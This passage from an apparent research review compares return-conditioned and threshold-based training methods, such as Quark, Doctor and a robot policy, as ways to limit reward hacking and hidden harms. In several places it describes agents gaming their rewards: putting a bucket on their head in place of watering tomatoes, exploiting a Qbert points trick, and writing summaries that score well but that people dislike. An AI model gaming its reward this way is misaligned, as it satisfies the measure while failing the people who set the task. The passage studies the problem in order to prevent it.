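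Yang and Zhang instead change the training. They shift the target up or down at random, and penalize the network if a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower target to one with a higher estimated value. The resulting policy makes a simulated cheetah run faster as the target rises, so they could control its speed through the return input alone, although the training data contained no speed targets. On a standard speed-tracking test, the policy scored −142. Five other return-conditioned programs trained on the same data scored −755 to −1,299, and programs trained on the speed task itself scored −39 to −274. A return threshold doesn't work for this task, because it lets the cheetah run faster than the target speed.

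In both programs, an action whose estimated value equals the target may be one that successful demonstrators never took. Neither program therefore samples from the exact-return distribution, and the limit on hidden cost no longer applies, even in games without luck. Both also become maximizers when the target is too high. Doctor then picks the action with the highest estimate, because that estimate is closest to the target, and Pei and colleagues recommend entering an impossible target to get the best performance. Yang and Zhang prove a similar result for their own method, assuming the data cover every action, and regard it as protection against erratic behavior. For a user worried about exploits in the reward, however, maximizing is the worst way to handle an impossible target.

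Pei and colleagues also report adverse events, or unsafe outcomes for patients, which are close to a hidden cost. In EpiCare, a simulated clinic, they trained on treatment records from a policy that imitates cautious doctors, then commanded either 40% or 80% of the highest return in the data and counted adverse events over 1,000 simulated treatments.

| Compared with imitating all the records | Clinical return | Adverse events |
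|---|---|---|
| Doctor, target 40% of the maximum | +22% | −52% |
| Doctor, target 80% of the maximum | +65% | −40% |

The higher target produced about 35% more return and 25% more adverse events than the lower one. Both targets were safer than plain imitation, so in these data better treatment and safer treatment mostly went together. The Decision Transformer's behavior barely changed with the target. The test is limited evidence on hidden cost, because a clinical return may already include a penalty for adverse events, and there was no threshold version to compare.

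### Language models that ask for the top fifth

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck et al., 2022), a method for training language models, is the closest method to a quantilizer in ordinary machine learning practice. It starts from a pretrained model and repeats three steps. First, the model writes texts, which are added to a pool. Next, the pool is sorted by reward and divided into equal groups, five in most experiments, each with its own marker. Finally, the model trains to produce each group's texts when given that group's marker, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. New texts are always generated with the best group's marker. With five groups, this sets a threshold at the top 20% of the pool, which rises as the pool improves.

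The main experiment used GPT-2, which was already dated in 2022, and rewarded low scores from a commercial toxicity detector. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here also with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 | 52% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity (lower means more fluent) | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
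| Variety of word pairs | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Fluency and variety weren't part of the reward, so the last two rows show side effects. Quark removed slightly more toxicity than PPO and harmed fluency less, while variety fell equally under both. This is modest evidence that, for the same gain in reward, a threshold does less damage than penalized maximization to qualities the reward leaves out. However, Quark also has its own penalty and runs for many rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

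Conditioning on the top fifth of the pool can make some texts more than five times as common as usual on a given prompt. Suppose the model writes a top-fifth text 39% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half. The average is 20%, but on the second kind of prompt, conditioning makes these texts 100 times as common, because the model can't choose its prompt. Lu and colleagues' sentiment experiment has prompts of the second kind. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued in a negative tone, Quark wrote positive continuations 47% of the time. That was the aim, but the same mechanism would amplify a rare harmful text with a high reward. Sorting the texts separately for each prompt would restore the fivefold limit in the first round.

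Quark's idea is now used mainly in a simpler form, training on a model's best outputs. Russo lists DeepSeek-R1 among the large systems that do this.

### Robots that ask for better-than-usual actions

The most practical results so far come from robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Every action in its training data is labeled either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot is in use, the model always gets the positive label.

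The advantage of an action is how much better things went than expected. The robot loses a point for every step until it finishes, and many points if it fails. A value function learns to predict the resulting return from the camera images. The advantage is the reward over the next stretch of steps, plus the predicted return after them, minus the predicted return before them. An action gets the positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold that depends on the task.

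Amin and colleagues condition on a threshold for single actions instead of complete plays. This is closer than a return threshold to Taylor's original quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected utility, because the value function averages out most of the luck that follows an action. Luck within the measured stretch still affects whether an action passes. Amin and colleagues set each threshold at the "30% percentile" of the value function's predictions, but don't make clear which side of it is labeled positive. If 30% of a task's actions pass, the label can multiply an average action's probability by about 3.3, and if 70% pass, by about 1.4. As with Quark's prompts, the factor can be larger in situations where few actions pass.

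Training begins with tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. The robot then practices a task, sometimes with a person taking over to correct mistakes, and the model trains again on all the data collected so far. Human corrections always count as positive. Each round restarts from the pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found helped limit drift.

On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the trained robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as earlier versions of the model. Failures fell by about half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. According to the report, conditioning also clearly outperformed a PPO-type method on the same robot data.

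Amin and colleagues could have favored better actions more strongly by raising the likelihood ratio to a power, a technique that image generators use. In the earlier example of two options that succeed 90% and 30% of the time, squaring the ratio raises the better one's share from 75% to 90%. They avoided high powers because these can drive the robot to extreme movements, and adjusted the threshold instead. They measured speed and had human raters judge success on several aspects of quality, so the results don't show what else the robots may have done differently.

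### The comparison that nobody has run

No published study appears to measure reward hacking, or harm the reward leaves out, under both an exact target and a threshold on the same data. Carey measures what the reward leaves out but tests only thresholds. Pei and colleagues count adverse events, but all their targets are exact.

Sam Marks has proposed experiments that come close. They would test the quantilizer version described earlier. Its target is the 95th percentile of past returns, which changes as the agent adds its own plays to the human demonstrations.

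- In gridworlds, which are small games on a board, people demonstrate the task as they want it done. In one, the agent should not push a box into a corner, where it would get stuck. In another, the agent should water tomatoes, but can also earn the reward by putting a bucket on its head. The experimenter checks that the agent behaves well after the demonstrations, and then records when the bad behavior appears during practice and whether it arrives suddenly or bit by bit.
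- A language model writes summaries for a reward model that no longer learns. In earlier work, training hard against such a frozen model produced summaries that scored well and that people disliked. The question is how quickly this happens to an agent that aims only for the 95th percentile.
- In the Atari game Qbert, there is a known trick for unlimited points, and the experimenter watches whether and when the agent finds it.

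Marks wants to compare these agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a model that maximizes reward under a KL penalty. The results would also be relevant to the earlier disagreement about whether a hack starts slowly.

The proposal needs one more group of agents to separate the two requests, so that one group aims at exactly the 95th percentile and the other imitates the whole top 5%. The calculations for moving targets predict that a high-scoring hack would spread from the first round in the group imitating the top 5%, but would hardly spread in the group aiming at the 95th percentile until it made up 5% of the data. A real network could blur this difference by generalizing from nearby scores.

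Carey's data would allow a first test without training a network. Each recording has both the agent's reward and the designer's measure, so an analyst could compare the recordings within a narrow band of rewards with all those above a threshold. The analyst should match the two groups on average reward, because recordings above a threshold of r have a higher average reward than those near r, which would explain some of any extra harm.
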